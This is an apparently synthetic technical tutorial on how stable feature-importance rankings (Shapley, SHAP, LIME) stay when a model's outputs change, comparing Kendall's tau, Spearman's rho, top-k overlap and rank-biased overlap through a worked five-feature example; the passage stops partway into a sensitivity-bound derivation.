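# How stable feature-importance rankings are when a model's outputs change slightly: sensitivity bounds and Kendall's tau

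## What a stable feature ranking is, and what can disturb it

A machine-learning model takes a row of features (for example, a loan applicant's income, age and debts) and returns an output, usually a single number such as the probability that the applicant will default. Feature-importance methods explain the model's behaviour by giving each feature an importance score for how much it matters to the output. Sorting the features by score gives a feature ranking.

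Many readers of these explanations use the ranking and pay little attention to the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe a scientist who predicts disease risk from patients' genes and then picks the highest-ranked genes for further study. If every score drops by the same few percent, she picks the same genes. A much smaller change would alter her selection if it swapped two genes on either side of the cut-off.

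A feature ranking is stable under a particular disturbance if its order stays the same. The definition has to specify the disturbance because a ranking that is stable under one may change greatly under another.

### Importance scores and the Shapley value

A local score measures a feature's importance for one prediction. Analysts usually get a global score, which covers a dataset, by averaging local scores over an explanation sample, the n data rows on which they run the method. The result depends on whether they average signed or absolute scores. If income raises the model's output by 0.3 for one applicant and lowers it by 0.3 for another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.3. This choice also affects local rankings, where a feature that scores −0.25 may come last in a signed ranking and first in an absolute one.

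Many popular methods are removal-based, which means they score features by comparing the model's outputs with and without them. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so in practice removing a feature means replacing its value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three ways to choose the replacements. The analyst can use fixed baseline values, draw from the data at large (the marginal distribution), or draw from values that are plausible given the remaining features (the conditional distribution). Averaging the output over the replacements gives $f(x_S)$, the model's output when it has only the features in the set $S$.

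The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, combines these outputs into one score per feature. For a model with $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr).$$

Each bracket is the amount that feature $i$ adds to a set $S$ that lacks it. The weights average these amounts over all sets of the same size, and then over the $d$ possible sizes.

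With two features, each score has only two brackets, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) writes them out. Suppose the output is 0.10 with no features, 0.40 with feature 1 alone, 0.30 with feature 2 alone and 0.70 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.30 on its own and 0.40 when feature 2 is present, so its score is their average, 0.35. Feature 2 adds 0.20 on its own and 0.30 when feature 1 is present, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.60, which is the prediction (0.70) minus the base value (the output with no features, 0.10). Shapley values always sum to this difference.

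The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Five features have 32 possible sets and twenty have more than a million, so software such as SHAP, which popularised Shapley values for explaining models, often uses a random sample of the sets.

### Four disturbances

An analyst who computes a feature ranking twice may get two different orders. The cause may be a change in the model's outputs on the same inputs, in the inputs themselves, in the rows of the explanation sample, or only in the explainer's random draws.

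The discussion below covers changes in the model's outputs. Their size is usually measured by the output change $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the original and changed models' outputs over the inputs that the feature-importance method queries. These inputs include artificial rows in which the method has replaced some feature values.

Retraining is the most obvious cause of a changed ranking. To reduce the computation needed for explanations, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, train a model on all the features but only some of the rows, then compare its outputs with those of a model of the same architecture trained on the full dataset. Retraining on the same rows with a new random seed can also change the ranking. Across 50 models trained on a breast-cancer dataset, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)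 reports a flip rate of 48 percent for worst perimeter and worst area, two features whose correlation is 0.98. That rate is close to chance, even though none of the individual rankings was wrong about its own model. Other studies had published the order of that pair as stable.

Retraining does not always disturb the ranking. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), adding synthetic examples of the rarer class to a credit dataset with 48 features distorted the model's probabilities but barely changed the order of the SHAP scores (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical orders). This was a preliminary check on one dataset, but it is enough to show that outputs can change visibly without scrambling the ranking.

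Compressing a model can also disturb its feature ranking. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, reduced the weights of five image classifiers to 8 bits and compared explanations before and after, using LIME, a removal-based method that fits a simple model around one prediction. The two sets of LIME scores had an average correlation of 0.987 for DenseNet161, but only 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0, which kept competitive accuracy. EfficientNet-B0's most important 20 percent of pixels before and after compression had an overlap of 0.143 (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set), compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of that size. LIME's own sampling noise may explain some of this loss, but probably not all of it, because DenseNet161's scores changed little under the same method, though the noise may differ between networks.

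Equal accuracy means that the two models are right about equally often on the test images. Their probabilities can still differ greatly, especially on the partly masked images that LIME feeds them, so we can't conclude that a tiny output change drastically changed the explanation.

A ranking's stability also depends on the attribution method. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) studies pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. Its explanations come from Grad-CAM, a method for images that relies on gradients, the local slopes of the output. Under heavy pruning, those gradients collapsed and the explanation maps degenerated, even where the network's internal activations kept most of their size. Two functions can stay within 0.01 of each other everywhere and still have very different slopes, so a small $\varepsilon$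 does not guarantee a stable gradient-based ranking. A small $\varepsilon$ can help with removal-based scores because they use only outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls for any claim of explanation stability to name the attribution method as well as the model.

Finally, the analyst may rescale the model's output without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides the raw scores (logits) by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) notes that this leaves the predicted class the same. In a two-class model, a logit difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.881. Dividing it by 1.05 gives 0.870, so the output at that input changes by about 0.01.

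Switching from log-odds to probabilities is a far bigger change. In Kumar and Chandran's probit model, the output before rescaling is $x_1 + x_2$, and the probability is the standard normal distribution function of that sum. Both features average 0, with standard deviations 2 and 1. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.2$, the Shapley scores for the unscaled output are 1 and 1.2, so feature 2 leads. For the probability, their formulas give 0.271 and 0.215, so feature 1 leads. Feature 1 varies more across the data, so learning its value removes more uncertainty, which affects the scores when the scale is curved. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains a similar reversal in plots of SHAP scores. Because the two outputs are in different units, a bound on $\varepsilon$ is of little use here, and the analyst has to fix the scale before comparing anything.

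Global rankings can change with the sample of rows used to explain the model, even when the model and its outputs stay fixed. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 independent samples of 50 rows from a bike-rental dataset and ranked the features of one model by SHAP each time. One order appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples and another, with the working-day and month features in different positions, in 29.1 percent. An analyst who retrains a model and also draws new rows cannot tell from the two rankings whether the new model or the new rows changed the order.

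Then there is the explainer's own random sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show two SHAP runs for one rejected credit applicant, with the same model and the same input, whose top three features have no member in common. To locate the source of such disagreement they use two random seeds, one for training and one for the background rows that supply replacement values, and vary one at a time. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets and the explainer's sampling more on the larger ones. (The separation is imperfect, because their second seed did not fully control which feature sets SHAP drew.)

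This last disturbance can be close to zero. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran SHAP 50 times per data point and found practically identical scores across runs on two of their four datasets, which they attributed to the large number of samples. More computation can reduce sampling noise, but not a real difference between two models.

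### Changed inputs, and the 2018 notion of stability

Much of the literature uses the word "stability" in a different sense. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) keep the model fixed, change the input slightly, and use a local Lipschitz constant to measure how much the explanation changes relative to the input.

If a function has a local Lipschitz constant $L$ at a point, moving the input a small distance from that point changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. For $x^2$ and moves of up to 0.1 from 3, $L = 6.1$ works. Moving from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by 0.61, which is 6.1 times 0.1. Near 0, the same function has a much smaller constant.

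Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat an explanation's list of importance scores as a function of the input. For each input, they search for the nearby input that gives the largest ratio of the distance between the two score lists to the distance between the two inputs. If inputs 0.1 apart have score lists 0.4 apart, the ratio is 4. They found large ratios for most of the methods they tried. In one case, a barely visible change to a dog photograph moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different map of important pixels.

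Conti and colleagues report the objection that this measure assumes the model behaves similarly on neighbouring inputs. One proposed fix divides by the distance between the model's outputs instead, but the measure still involves only one model.

Stability against changed inputs and stability against changed outputs are independent. Suppose one linear model has weights 0.50 and 0.49 on two features, and another has 0.49 and 0.50. Both models' Shapley scores change slowly and smoothly with the input. But for an applicant one unit above average on both features, the models rank the features in opposite orders, even though both predict 0.99 if the features average zero. Conversely, the Lipschitz constant may be enormous for a very jagged model, but $\varepsilon$ is 0 between that model and an exact copy, and Lin and colleagues point out that any removal-based method then gives both models equal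 scores.

Sengupta and colleagues introduce one of their theorems as a result about small output perturbations, but its inequality limits how much a function's output changes when one *input* feature changes. The theorem therefore does not guarantee stability under retraining.

Their work also relies on moments, which are averages of powers of a variable. The first moment is the mean. The second moment is the average square, or the variance if measured from the mean. The outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 have mean 0.5, average square 0.337 and variance 0.087. A moment bound is a limit on such an average, such as a variance of at most 0.1. It limits the typical size of a variable, but a single output can still lie far from the rest.

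### A five-feature example

The running example is a model with five features, A to E. For one input, it predicts 0.89 against a base value of 0.10. An analyst computes signed Shapley scores for that input, retrains the model, and computes them again.

| Feature | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.168 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.172 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.11 |
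| E | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All the scores are positive, so the signed and absolute rankings agree. The original order is A, B, C, D, E and the new one is A, C, B, D, E. The score change $\Delta$ is the largest difference between a feature's score before and after. Here it is 0.012, for both B and C. They swapped places because the gap between their scores was only 0.02 and each score moved 0.012 towards the other. B and C are now a discordant pair, meaning that the two rankings place them in opposite orders. The other nine pairs keep their order.

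Both columns sum to 0.79, so the prediction is 0.89 before and after, and checking only the prediction would miss the swap. The outputs differ only when some features are removed. One change that fits the table adds 0.012 to the output whenever C is present and subtracts 0.012 whenever B is present, so the two cancel when both are present. Under this change, the outputs differ by at most 0.012 over all 32 feature sets, which is the true $\varepsilon$. The analyst knows only that they differ by at most 0.015.

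The analyst wants to use that 0.015 to find out which parts of the ranking are safe. The analyst first chooses a measure of agreement, such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The next step is to bound how much the scores can change when the outputs change by 0.015, then compare that bound with the gaps between features' scores to bound how much the ranking can change. The analyst then sets a sample size large enough to keep noise in the scores small relative to the gaps, and runs the test on the two models.

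## Comparing two rankings: Kendall's tau and the choice between rank and magnitude

In the running example, retraining swapped features B and C in the ranking and left the other nine pairs in order. Whether this is a large change depends on the measure. Rank measures, such as Kendall's tau, use only the order of the features. Magnitude measures use the scores themselves, for instance by taking the distance between the old and new lists of scores. A rank measure can show a large change where a magnitude measure shows almost none, and vice versa.

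### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature higher, and discordant if, like B and C, it changes order. A model with $d$ features has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs. If $n_c$ of them are concordant and $n_d$ are discordant, then

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. In the running example, the rankings disagree on only one of the ten pairs, B and C, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

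In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) calculate the same quantity from signs. For each pair of features, they multiply the sign of the difference between the two scores before the change by the sign of the difference after it. The product is +1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. Tau is the average of these products over all pairs.

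For B and C, the difference is +0.02 before retraining and −0.004 after. The signs are opposite, so the pair contributes −1. The sizes 0.02 and 0.004 don't affect the result, and most of the arguments for and against tau are based on that fact.

When no scores tie, every pair that is not discordant is concordant, and the formula becomes $\tau = 1 - 4n_d/(d(d-1))$. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking creates exactly one discordant pair, which lowers $\tau$ by $4/(d(d-1))$, or 0.2 with 5 features, about 0.01 with 20 and 0.0004 with 100.

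A value of tau is therefore hard to interpret without the number of features. With 5 features, a tau of 0.8 means that one pair of neighbours swapped. With 20 features, it means that 19 pairs are discordant, which could result from the leading feature dropping to last place while the others keep their order.

Some papers report the Kendall distance, which is the share of discordant pairs. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) describes it as the smallest number of neighbour swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, divided by the number of pairs. In the paper's example, turning A, B, C into B, A, C takes one swap and there are three pairs, so the distance is 1/3. Tau is 1 minus twice the distance, so it also happens to be 1/3 there. In the running example, the distance is 0.1.

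### Ties

A pair of features with equal scores is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds 0 to the sum. If the analyst in the running example rounds all scores to two decimals before ranking, B and C both score 0.17 after retraining. The other nine pairs are concordant, so rounding alone raises tau from 0.8 to 0.9.

The plain formula also has a defect when ties are common. If both rankings tie the same pair, they agree completely, yet tau falls short of 1. A variant called tau-b corrects this by leaving tied pairs out of the denominator:

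$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0 - t_1)(n_0 - t_2)}},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. For the rounded scores it gives $9/\sqrt{10 \times 9}$, or 0.95. Without ties it equals the plain tau.

The choice of formula matters greatly when explanations are sparse. Hwang and colleagues' study of repeated SHAP runs includes a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features and limits each explanation to ten non-zero scores, so the other 268 features tie at zero. For two identical explanations of this kind, the plain formula gives 0.07 and tau-b gives 1.

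Breaking ties arbitrarily is worse. Suppose the software orders tied features by column, and two explanations share no non-zero features. The many features that are zero in both explanations are then automatically ranked in the same order, so tau is about 0.86. Tau-b is −0.04 for the same two explanations.

The formula printed in a paper may also differ from the one its software computes. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) prints the plain version of tau but uses the SciPy library, whose default is tau-b. An analyst who wants to reproduce a published tau should check which version the code returns and how it handles zeros.

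### Spearman's rho and top-k overlap

Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, uses how far each feature moves in the ranking. If feature $i$ has rank $R_i$ before the change and $R'_i$ after it, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

B and C each move one place, so the sum of squared moves is 2 and rho is 0.9. Because rho squares the moves, a feature that moves many places affects it disproportionately. If A fell from first to last and every other feature moved up one place, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0. Mikriukov and colleagues use tau to measure the stability of individual explanations, because it responds more to local swaps, and rho to measure overall trends.

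Rho's insensitivity to small moves can make long rankings look more stable than they are. In the resampling check on a credit dataset with 48 features, the SHAP rankings before and after resampling had a rho of 0.96. Swapping the first and twentieth features and leaving the other 46 in place would also have given a rho of 0.96. A value this high indicates broad agreement but doesn't rule out a large change at the top of the list.

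Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. In the running example it is 1 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$ (A and B against A and C), and 1 again for $k=3$. The swap lowers the overlap only when the cut-off falls between the two swapped features.

Many papers report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set. An overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$. The Jaccard index of 0.143 between EfficientNet-B0's most important pixels before and after compression therefore means an overlap of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance.

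Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used rank measures in an early study of fragile explanations, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They looked for barely visible changes to an image that keep the predicted class but alter the map of important pixels. They chose Spearman's rho because explanation methods rank all the features, and top-k overlap because readers often care only about the highest-ranked ones. (Wang and Kong list the paper among studies that used Kendall's tau, but it used Spearman's rho.) Even when they moved each pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels at random, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for all three explanation methods they tested.

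### Where in the list the swap falls

Swapping the two most important features lowers tau exactly as much as swapping the two least important. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, make this their main objection to both tau and rho. They study LIME, which explains a text classifier's prediction with a list of words in order of importance. Their algorithm replaces a few words in a document to change LIME's list as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, so it needs a measure of how similar two lists are.

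They require four properties of the measure: it should give more weight to changes near the top, use the scores as well as the order, handle lists that contain different words, and handle lists of different lengths. Tau has none of these properties. In their appendix, swapping the first two letters of the alphabet gives the same tau as swapping the last two, although tau is listed in their summary table as giving more weight to the top. They add that a single swap changes tau less as the list grows, as the 4/(d(d−1)) formula implies.

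Two of these objections do not apply when an analyst compares a model with its retrained version, because both rankings then contain the same features and have the same length. Both objections apply again if the explainer prints only its ten highest-ranked features, because the two runs may print different ones.

The remedy Burger and colleagues adopt is rank-biased overlap, or RBO. It computes the top-k overlap at every depth of the list and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the shallow depths. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

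$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the overlap of the top $\ell$ features and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. They set $p = 1 - 1/d$, which is 0.8 for five features. In the running example only $A_2$ falls short of 1. It is 0.5, with a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so RBO is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

The measures compare as follows on five features that start in the order A, B, C, D, E.

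| Change to the ranking | Tau | Rho | Top-2 overlap | RBO ($p=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B and C swap | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| D and E swap | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| A falls to last place | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| The order reverses | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.53 |

RBO gives different values for the three swaps, while tau gives all three the same value, as does rho. RBO values are hard to interpret at first, since even a complete reversal gives 0.53 here. A different $p$ would change every figure in the column, so a reported RBO needs to include its $p$.

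Liu and Udell weight Kendall's distance by multiplying any swap involving rank $k$ by $1/k$, because in practice identifying the best predictors matters more than ordering all of them. If $k$ is the position nearer the top, the swap of B and C counts half as much as a swap of A and B would. They also cut the lists off after ten features to save computing time.

Burger and colleagues also tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice. When RBO guided their search for word replacements, the top words moved about 22 percent further on average than when Euclidean or similar distances guided it. But they judged success by changes in rank, and a search guided by a rank measure should be expected to change ranks more, so this is weaker evidence for RBO than the 22 percent suggests. Even with success judged this way, the distance-guided search did slightly better on their shortest texts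 against one of the three classifiers.

### Why a significant tau does not establish stability

Statistical software usually returns a p-value along with tau. The p-value is the probability of agreement at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated, with every order equally likely. A small p-value is grounds for rejecting the idea that the rankings are unrelated, but no one expects them to be unrelated when a model is retrained on similar data.

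With 20 features, a tau of 0.4 is significant by the usual standard, with a p-value of about 0.01, even though 57 of the 190 pairs are in opposite orders. With few features, even a perfect match can fail to be significant. For example, two unrelated rankings of three features match one time in six.

The same applies to top-k overlap. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of 50,000 would share about 2 percent of their pixels on average. An overlap of 25 percent would be overwhelming evidence that the overlap wasn't due to chance, but the explanation would still be unstable.

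A better reference is the disagreement to expect between two noisy copies of one ranking. Hwang and colleagues compute this with the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and multiplies the probability of any other ranking by a number $q$ below 1 for each discordant pair between the two. At $q = 0.4$, a ranking with one discordant pair is 0.4 times as probable as the central ranking, and one with two is 0.16 times as probable. They draw pairs of rankings around the same centre and use their average disagreement as the reference.

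The standard of comparison depends on $q$, and Hwang and colleagues chose values around 0.4 because these roughly match the variation they observed. With five features and $q = 0.4$, a draw reproduces the central ranking only about 17 percent of the time. They state that their reference bands are not confidence intervals and have no fixed false-alarm rate. An analyst who knows how the explanation will be used can set a more meaningful standard directly, such as "the same three features in at least 95 percent of retrained models".

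### The case for rank

The best reason to measure ranks is that people use them, as the scientist choosing genes does. If every score grows by the same factor, her choice doesn't change, so the measure shouldn't change either.

Doubling every score in the running example gives 0.60, 0.36, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.08. The Euclidean distance between the old and new lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.40, about 24 times the distance for the swap of B and C (0.017). However, the doubling leaves tau at 1, while the swap lowers it to 0.8.

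The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, including taking logarithms of positive scores. Burger and colleagues give an example where three words have weights 3, 2 and 1 in one explanation and 4, 3 and 2 in another. The distance between the lists is 1.73, but the order is the same. They decline to set a threshold on such distances because an analyst may not know how much a given difference in weight matters.

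Ranks also have no units, so an analyst can compare methods whose scores have different scales. Shapley values are in the units of the model's output and may be negative, while the importance score that Sengupta and colleagues propose always lies between 0 and 1. Tau between the two rankings is meaningful, provided both rank features by absolute score or neither method produces negative scores, but a Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores would not be.

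This invariance covers only a rescaling of the scores. Rescaling the model's output can reorder them, as the change from the unscaled output to probabilities did in the probit example. For an absolute ranking, the rescaling must also apply to the absolute scores. Subtracting 0.2 from every signed score in the running example keeps the signed order but moves E from last to first in the absolute ranking, because its score becomes −0.16 and the others end up closer to zero.

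### The case for magnitude

Tau falls by the same amount whether the two scores that swap places were nearly equal or very different. B and C were 0.02 apart, and small changes were enough to swap them. A and B were 0.12 apart. They could swap if A fell to 0.235 and B rose to 0.245, a Euclidean change of 0.092, which is more than five times the change that swapped B and C. Tau is 0.8 in both cases.

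Near-ties can make tau very low even when scores barely change. Suppose three features score 0.201, 0.200 and 0.199, and after retraining they score 0.199, 0.200 and 0.201. No score has moved by more than 0.002, but every pair is discordant and tau is −1. A sensible reader would call the three features equally important in both explanations. Wang and Kong object to Pearson's correlation as a measure of agreement because it fluctuates widely when scores vary little. Pearson's correlation is also −1 in this example, so tau has the same problem.

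Tau also misses changes in a score that do not move it past another score. If A's score fell from 0.30 to 0.19, A would still come first and tau would be 1, although A would have lost more than a third of its contribution. An earlier statement to the applicant that feature A added 30 percentage points to the predicted probability would now be 11 points too high. The doubling that counted in favour of ranks is a problem here, because it would make every such statement wrong by a factor of two.

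Kendall's tau also doesn't reflect changes of sign when the analyst ranks features by absolute score. A feature whose score goes from 0.30 to −0.30 keeps its rank. In a loan model, that feature would have gone from raising the applicant's predicted risk to lowering it.

Choosing a different rank measure can answer the objection about position in the list, but not these objections, because RBO and top-k overlap also discard the sizes of the gaps. In the three-feature case above, the top-1 overlap is 0, and it would still be 0 if the leading feature had been ten times as important as the rest.

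The choice between rank and magnitude depends on whether a near-tie matters to the person using the explanation. If a lender must give an applicant exactly two reasons for a decision, the ranking determines whether B or C goes into the letter, and it makes no difference to the applicant that the scores were close. If an engineer only wants to know roughly what drives the model, a swap between features scoring 0.168 and 0.172 is noise. An analyst can serve both readers by listing the discordant pairs with their gaps, since a pair can swap only if its scores move towards each other by more than the gap between them.

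For images, a pixel-by-pixel ranking may greatly overstate how different two importance maps look, because neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable to a viewer. Neither side of the argument addresses this. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of the importance map moved across the picture, and found that this matched their visual impression of change better than Spearman's rho or top-k overlap did. Random noise changed the ranks of many individual pixels but left the overall shape of the map much as it was. Features in a table, such as income and age, are not interchangeable like neighbouring pixels.

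### Repeated SHAP runs, measured both ways

Hwang and colleagues applied magnitude and rank measures to the same sets of explanations. They used five types of model and four tabular datasets, each with 8 to 16 features. For each test case, they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they computed the Euclidean distance between the scores, the Jaccard distance between the top-3 sets, and RBO.

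They then counted how often each measure exceeded a reference level. For Euclidean distance, this share of cases rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model. It was far higher for the top-3 sets. With FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, it was 24 percent on income data, 28 percent on German credit data, 30 percent on diabetes data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit dataset. Someone using only Euclidean distance would have judged all of these explanations stable.

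The contrast comes partly from the two reference levels. The level for the top-3 sets is lower than the smallest possible non-zero distance, so any change of membership exceeds it. The level for Euclidean distance comes from simulated explanations that divide a total score of 0.4 at random among the features. With the settings for the ten-feature credit data, the formula sets this level at about 0.125. The swap of B and C would have to be seven times as large to reach it, which helps explain why hardly any pair of runs did. A lower Euclidean level would have narrowed the difference.

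The raw counts do not depend on a reference level, and some are still high. With FT-Transformer on the larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs, and at least two of the five runs disagreed about it for 67.7 percent of the 9,000 test applicants. On the German credit and diabetes data, the top feature differed in only 4.4 and 5.9 percent of pairs, and the instability mostly affected second and third place.

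Near-ties explain part of this. For the rejected applicant whose runs had entirely different top-three lists, the four highest median scores were 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. The score for savings status, which had the highest median, ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 over the five runs, a spread several times the gaps between neighbouring medians. Near-ties do not explain why the number of existing credits scored 0.004 in one run and 0.084 in another, moving between eleventh and second place. A magnitude measure applied to that feature would have shown the instability just as well as a rank measure. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

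With more background rows, fewer pairs had different top-3 sets. On the larger credit dataset, the share fell from 49 percent with 100 rows to 19 percent with 1,600.

The study also shows why rank stability alone is not enough to choose a method. Using 100 cluster centres of the data as the background reduces the noise, so SHAP runs agree closely with one another, but the features are then ranked by a slightly different quantity. For the decision tree on the larger credit dataset, 89 percent of the resulting top-3 sets differed from those obtained with the full training data as background, compared with 6 percent when the background was a random sample of rows.

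### Cosine similarity, and training for stable rankings

Some researchers want to train models whose explanations keep features in the same order, but tau is hard to use for this. Training adjusts a model in small steps and needs a measure that changes smoothly, whereas tau stays constant until two scores cross and then jumps. Earlier methods therefore penalised the distance between two lists of scores. Wang and Kong argue that distance is a poor measure of how well order is preserved. They show three altered explanations of one image that are equally far from the original explanation but have very different values of tau.

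In the running example, retraining lowered B's importance by 0.012 and raised C's by the same amount. If it had raised B's and lowered C's instead, the Euclidean distance would still be 0.017, but the gap between B and C would have widened to 0.044 and tau would be 1.

Wang and Kong propose cosine similarity instead. It treats each list of scores as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Like tau, it does not change when every score doubles. Their theorem concerns an explanation $Y$ with random positive scores and two others, $X$ and $X'$, with no negative scores. If $X$ can be turned into $X'$ by steps that each swap two scores or shrink one, and no step raises the cosine similarity with $Y$, then the expected tau between $X$ and $Y$ is at least as high as that between $X'$ and $Y$.

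This result applies only to non-negative scores, so it generally doesn't cover signed Shapley values. It also holds only on average, so it gives no guarantee for a single comparison. In the running example, the cosine similarity is 0.999 whether B and C swap or move apart. An analyst who wants to know whether a ranking held should compute tau and keep cosine similarity for training, where a smooth substitute for tau is necessary.

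Their experiments test both kinds of penalty on image classifiers. An attacker alters each image slightly to disrupt the explanation, and they report the top-k overlap and tau between the explanations before and after the attack. One rival method, introduced by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues in 2019, penalises distance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the better version of this method raised the overlap from 47 percent under ordinary training to 79 percent, and tau from 0.17 to 0.69. Penalising distance can therefore protect the order very well, even if distance is a flawed measure.

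The best combination in Wang and Kong's results adds the cosine penalty to TRADES, an existing method that makes predictions robust to altered images. On CIFAR-10 its tau was also 0.69, the same to two decimals as TRADES without the penalty. The penalty raised tau substantially on the two simpler datasets. On handwritten digits, tau rose from 0.21 to 0.45, compared with 0.22 for Chen's method. Wang and Kong claim that the penalty improves both overlap and tau for every method they add it to, but their table has exceptions. With standard adversarial training on the digits, both fell slightly.

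Overlap and tau can also rank the methods in the table differently. On CIFAR-10, one competing method had an overlap of 72 percent and a tau of 0.55, while another had 70 percent and 0.69. A user would choose the first to keep the same top pixels, or the second to keep the whole order stable.

### Which measures to report

The choice should follow from what the reader does with the explanation. In most cases one rank measure and one magnitude figure are enough.

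| Use of the explanation | Rank measure | Magnitude figure |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the $k$ highest features | Top-k overlap at that $k$ | Gap between the scores ranked $k$ and $k+1$ |
| Reading a short list from the top | RBO with its $p$, and how often the leading feature changes | Gaps between the listed scores |
| Relying on the whole order | Tau-b, with the number of features | Gap of each discordant pair |
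| Quoting scores as amounts | Tau-b as a supplement | Score change $\Delta$, and any changes of sign |
| Comparing methods with different scales | Tau-b or top-k overlap | None, since the scores have no common unit |

Tau is also useful to an analyst who wants a guarantee in advance. When there are no ties, it depends only on the number of discordant pairs, so a limit on how many pairs can swap also limits how far tau can fall.

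The analyst should fix the measure, the value of $k$ and the choice between signed and absolute scores before seeing the second ranking. In the running example, a lender who gives applicants two reasons would report a top-2 overlap of 0.5 and an original gap of 0.02 at the cut-off. A lender who gives three reasons would report a top-3 overlap of 1 and a gap of 0.05. Both reports are correct, but an analyst who chose $k=3$ after seeing the swap would be hiding it.

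## Bounding how far importance scores move when outputs move

The analyst in the running example knows that the two models' outputs differ by at most 0.015 on the inputs the method queries. A removal-based importance score can therefore move by at most twice that amount, or 0.03. The analyst cannot bound how far a gradient-based score moves without knowing more about the models.

### Removal-based scores are weighted sums of outputs

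With five features, a removal-based method can query 32 outputs, one for each set of features it keeps. Put them in a list $v$, with the entry $v_S = f(x_S)$ for the set $S$. Lin and colleagues show that Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and several other kinds of score all have the form

$$\phi = Av,$$

where $A$ is a table of weights with one row per feature and one column per set. The weights depend on the method and the number of features. They are the same for every model.

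A leave-one-out score is the output with all features minus the output with feature $i$ missing, so its row contains one +1, one −1 and zeros. A Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences $f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)$, with weights that sum to 1. Its row therefore has positive entries that sum to 1 on the sets that contain $i$, and negative entries that sum to −1 on the sets that lack it. The Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, averages the same differences with equal weights, so its positive and negative entries also sum to 1 and −1.

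Now replace the model $f$ with a changed model $g$ whose output for every set differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The score of feature $i$ changes by

$$|\phi_i(g)-\phi_i(f)| = \Bigl|\sum_S A_{iS}\,\bigl(g(x_S)-f(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr| \le \sum_S |A_{iS}|\,\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon,$$

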